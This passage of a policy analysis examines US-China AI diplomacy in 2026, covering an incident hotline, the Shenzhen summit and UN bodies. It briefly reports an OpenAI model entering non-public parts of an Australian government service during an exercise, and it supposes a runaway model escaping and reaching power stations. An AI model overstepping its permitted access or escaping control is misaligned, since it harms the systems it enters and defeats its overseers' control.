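Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The real hotline was a teleprinter link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. It proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to help the ship, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war.

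AI could produce similar confusion. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model in an internal exercise entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether an American company had lost control of its software or an American agency was spying.

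Suppose Beijing initially puts the chance of a deliberate attack in such a case at 30 percent. It expects Washington to send a warning after 90 percent of real accidents, and also after 50 percent of attacks, as a cover story. If a warning arrives, the chance of an attack falls to about 19 percent. If none arrives, it rises to about 68 percent, because silence is more likely after an attack than after an accident. Now suppose the two governments have never settled which accidents to report, so Washington sends a warning after only half of them. Warnings are then equally likely after accidents and attacks, so Beijing's estimate stays at 30 percent whether or not one arrives.

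The rules for using the channel therefore matter about as much as the channel itself, and they were still missing in mid-November. EconoTimes found no public statement of which incidents the governments should report, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Before the September summit, the United States had proposed a system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. That would have started to define which incidents to report, but the White House left it out of its description of the deal. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warns that without shared criteria a government could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

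The Americans and the Soviets took eight years to fill a similar gap. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war, and to give advance notice of some missile launches. AI incidents are harder to define because models constantly misbehave in small ways, and a company may need days to work out what its own model did. The company would also have to tell its government before the government could tell anyone else.

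A channel also helps only if both sides are willing to use it. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call.

### Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent outlined his hopes for that month's meeting. He wanted the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese summary of the September agreement had mentioned neither. He also wanted both sides to "harbor no illusions" about their differences. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)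 notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow down.

Exchanging testing methods could be valuable because a method for testing whether an AI system can help make a biological weapon reveals much less about who is ahead than the test results do. In some models of an AI race, a government that learns how good its rival's AI is may decide to speed up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information of this kind, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that.

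Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control." EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the wider summit the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, although he also thought the technology's harmful elements needed careful management. The two leaders' statements are compatible, since two governments can coordinate without global rules, but they leave very little room for an institution with powers of its own.

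The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. He counted this among the trip's main achievements, AsiaOne reported.

If both leaders did agree to this, it goes well beyond Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the evidence is weaker. Both governments reported the Lima commitment, whereas Xinhua's account of Shenzhen mentions no military agreement, and Xi's remark about human control would apply equally to civilian chatbots. Bessent referred to "any" military decisions at one point and "major" operations at another, and a commitment limited to major operations could exclude most of what armed drones do. Involvement is also a looser standard than control, since a commander who approves the launch of a thousand drones and lets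 them choose their own targets has arguably been involved.

Even a strict version would do little to reduce the fear of domination. If the United States built a superintelligence and used it to disarm China, an American president would presumably give the order, so a human would be involved in the decision. The rule instead addresses the danger that machines could start or widen a war before anyone can stop them.

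It is unclear whether the dialogue due in November took place. As of 17 November, the two governments had still not announced a date. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, which could mean that the leaders' conversation was the promised exchange or that it would prepare for one among officials. Neither his account of Shenzhen nor Xinhua's mentions a session of the dialogue or names anyone who took part in one.

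### The United Nations and Shanghai

China prefers to set rules on AI through the United Nations, where the two countries cooperated in a small way in 2024. China co-sponsored an American resolution in the General Assembly on safe and trustworthy AI, and a few months later the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use the technology.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality. They publish an annual report that reviews the evidence on AI's risks and benefits but may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and researchers. The resolution scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.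 Neither body can inspect laboratories or issue binding orders, and both deal only with civilian uses.

The United States opposed even this panel. When the General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026, 117 countries, including China and many American allies, voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

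The panel could still reduce fear somewhat. If independent experts, including Americans and Chinese, reported that a few months' head start could not give either country a decisive lead, both governments would have a reason to relax. An equally careful report might conclude the opposite and alarm them. In either case, the experts would not have access to the companies' unreleased models and could not study military AI, which is what a government most wants to know about if it fears domination.

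China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced the plan in Shanghai in July 2025, and Xi promoted it to Asian and Pacific leaders that November. China invited other countries to help found it and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Under the original outline, it would encourage joint research, help developing countries acquire AI, and align national rules and technical standards more closely. It would not inspect data centres or limit what its members could train, so it would not stop either superpower from dominating the other.

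Such an organisation might attract poorer countries by offering them technology and a say in the rules, but Washington would be very unlikely to join. Three days before Li's announcement, the White House had published its AI Action Plan, which recommended countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The American government won't accept even a panel of experts at the UN, so it would hardly trust an organisation based in China. Beijing would not trust Forethought's coalition under American leadership either.

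Washington has instead been building its own groups, and in November 2026 it signed an AI supply chain agreement with nine countries. Asked whether the agreement would affect the coming US–China summit, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed and exclusive "small circles," according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). She added that the two sides were still in contact about the summit.

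### Do these agreements pass the five tests?

Through the incident channel, each government would learn only about the incidents the other chose to report. The agreements don't provide for visits to data centres or counts of chips, so someone planning a secret training run could attend every session of the dialogue without revealing the plan.

Only the two understandings on weapons limit either country's lead in AI or what it may do with that lead, and nobody can verify compliance with them. The Cold War hotline, set up in 1963, didn't limit either side's lead or its use either. The Soviet Union kept building missiles and had overtaken the United States in land-based ones by about 1970.

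A prompt warning could help a great deal in an accident, because it might give a country a few hours to disconnect its power stations from the internet before a runaway model reached them. But it would give almost no protection to a country that held back while its rival secretly kept racing.

The agreements also depend heavily on the people who made them. The Geneva talks did not outlast Biden's presidency. Two months after those talks, China suspended separate nuclear arms control talks over US arms sales to Taiwan. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" the two countries would never have a problem. Ng (2026) quotes this as a sign of warmth in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, but it offers little reassurance about what happens when one of them leaves.

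The agreements create no danger of a new dominant power, because the dialogue, the channel and the UN bodies have no power that anyone could misuse. This lack of power is also why the agreements fail the other tests.

### Has either government changed course?

If the talks had built much trust, at least one government should have slowed down, given something up or described the other as less threatening. Washington has shown little sign of this. Trump agreed to the alert system in September but told reporters he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. After Shenzhen, Bessent still wanted American laboratories to stay ahead, and he insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition." The Commerce Department announced new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies three days before Trump and Xi met.

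There is little sign of trust on the Chinese side either. November's *Qiushi* essay complained of declining trust between the major powers, and Chinese buyers were still ordering few American chips.

There is some evidence of a more modest change, which is that China has become more willing to keep talking during disputes. In August 2022 it suspended several sets of talks with the United States after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In November 2026 it went ahead with the summit only days after the United States tightened the chip rules and signed the supply-chain agreement. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Beijing may have wanted only lower tariffs, but an agreement on AI has a better basis if talks continue through such disputes.

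The channel might matter most in a future emergency. If an AI model escaped and one government warned the other promptly and truthfully, even though this hurt its own reputation, the other would learn more about its intentions than it could from summits. A false or late warning would damage trust by a similar amount.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. They could agree there on which incidents to report and who will answer the calls, without any global rules. But the United States, the host, has already asked the G20 not to govern AI. The two leaders also have to finish their tariff cuts and decide what to do about a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027, so AI may again be a low priority.
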